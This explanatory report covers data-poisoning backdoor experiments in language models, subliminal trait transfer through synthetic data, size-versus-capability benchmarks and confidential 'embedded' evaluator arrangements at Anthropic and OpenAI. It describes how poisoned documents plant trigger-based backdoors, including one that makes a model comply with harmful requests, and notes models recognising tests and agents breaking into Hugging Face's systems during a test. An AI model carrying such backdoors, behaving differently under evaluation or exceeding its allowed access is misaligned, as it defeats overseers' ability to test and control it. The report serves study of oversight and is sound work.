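Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of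 text. With three repetitions of each combination, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, meaning that the model would produce gibberish when the trigger phrase was present and write normally otherwise.

To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

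In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during later training on example conversations, made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

These results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, which have many times more than the 13 billion parameters tested. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless behaviour to plant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. But if 250 documents were still enough for a model trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3, they would make up only about one token in 35 million of its training data.

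An exact token count would be almost useless for assessing the risk of data poisoning. A safety researcher would want to know which sources the public could edit, when the developer copied them and how it checked them. But publishing a detailed list of sources could help attackers decide where to plant their documents, so the risk of poisoning is a better reason to show the list to a trusted evaluator than to publish it.

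#### Traits passed from one model to another

Text written by other models raises a similar problem. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with suspicious associations.

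The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. So to judge the risk, an outsider would need to know which model wrote the synthetic text and how that model was related to the one trained on the text. A typical phrase in system cards, "synthetic data from other models", includes neither detail.

Some developers disclose enough for outsiders to begin judging how likely this effect is. OpenAI names three earlier models that produced synthetic data for Astra but says Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model, so the effect seems less likely. xAI started Grok 4.6 from a saved copy of Grok 4.5 and also used Grok 4.5 to write some of Grok 4.6's training examples, which is much closer to the conditions of the experiment. An evaluator couldn't learn of either step from the token count, but knowing about both would be a good reason to test whether Grok 4.6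 inherited anything harmful, even though it may not have.

Without the developer's help, outsiders can look for mistakes that models share. Li tested models on obscure facts and compared Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other developers' models. When ERNIE and one of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 36% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. Li thinks Baidu may have trained ERNIE on text from several other models. But these comparisons tend to involve few shared mistakes, and the test can't show what else might have passed between the models.

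### The case for testing behaviour instead

Developers can reply that the public doesn't need these figures because it can test what a model does. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power station, a realistic test of that skill is much better evidence than the number of parameters, because a small model may pass a test that a larger one fails.

Li's results support this argument. He compared several tests by how closely open-weight models' scores followed model size, and estimated how much scores rose each month among models of the same size.

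| Test | Models compared | Variation in scores explained by size | Monthly change at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 91.0% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 90.4% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 70.5% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 25 | 68.9% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 30 | 52.0% | +1.99 points |

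A new model would be expected to score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond than a model of the same size from a year earlier. A rule that treated every model above a certain size as dangerous would therefore miss a growing number of capable small models. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, but lawmakers use them because a developer can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model.

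The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores came from the developers. Some of the rise could come from models that had seen the questions, and nobody can estimate how much without figures on the overlap between the test and the training data. Size is a good guide to how many obscure facts a model knows, so if a dangerous task depends on rarely published details, a larger model may be more likely to know them, though a direct test would still be better evidence.

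Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears in its input. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could find it only by luck.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, the developer may have been using earlier versions internally for months. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where its staff use the model.

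Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Knowing the parameter count would not have helped either. An outsider would have needed to watch the training and testing as they happened.

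### Confidential access

A developer can show information to outside evaluators and let them publish their conclusions without the underlying figures. Anthropic describes this as its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

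In the year before September 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, helped review several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. That September, Dario Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

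Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence bar evaluators from holding its equity or depending on it financially.

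METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

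Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- **First level:** evaluators study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Second level:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.
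- **Third level:** evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as at the second level. Only METR has this so far.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see a model's architecture. Reuters reports that architecture is off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, lists the same three categories as information that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. If UA.News is right, METR could know how many experts a model has but be unable to publish the number. Reuters' account is probably safer to rely on because it is more direct. Neither account makes clear whether architecture includes the parameter count.

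Withholding the architecture would hurt some assessments, such as whether a model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text, which would make it harder to monitor. But METR would need only the training data and the records of how Anthropic prepared it to check a filter, look for poisoned documents or find out which model wrote the synthetic data. Neither the data nor the records are on the reported list of exclusions.

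Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Evaluators could test a claim about filtering this way. They could search the stored dataset for material the developer says it removed, and they could pass several hundred known dangerous documents through the filter and count how many it caught. The public would learn whether the filter worked without seeing the documents or the full list of sources.

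Evaluators could use the same approach to answer some questions about capability. They could report, for example, that a new model used more pretraining compute than the last one, or that 3% of a benchmark's questions were in its training data. Forecasters would then know whether compute had gone up or down, though not the exact figure.

The public would have to trust the evaluators, who have a great deal to examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, while METR's staff could spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His criticism applies best to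 a general audit, since six people could probably check one filtering claim thoroughly.

Independence is harder to secure, because the companies choose their evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Openness about limits is especially important for training data. If evaluators report that they found no poisoned documents, readers need to know whether they searched the whole dataset or only a sample that the company selected.

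On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible partners and is glad OpenAI acted without being forced to. He thinks the agreements may meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement on outside auditors that leading AI companies signed in September. But he argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged, and hopes OpenAI will use this first phase to work towards it.
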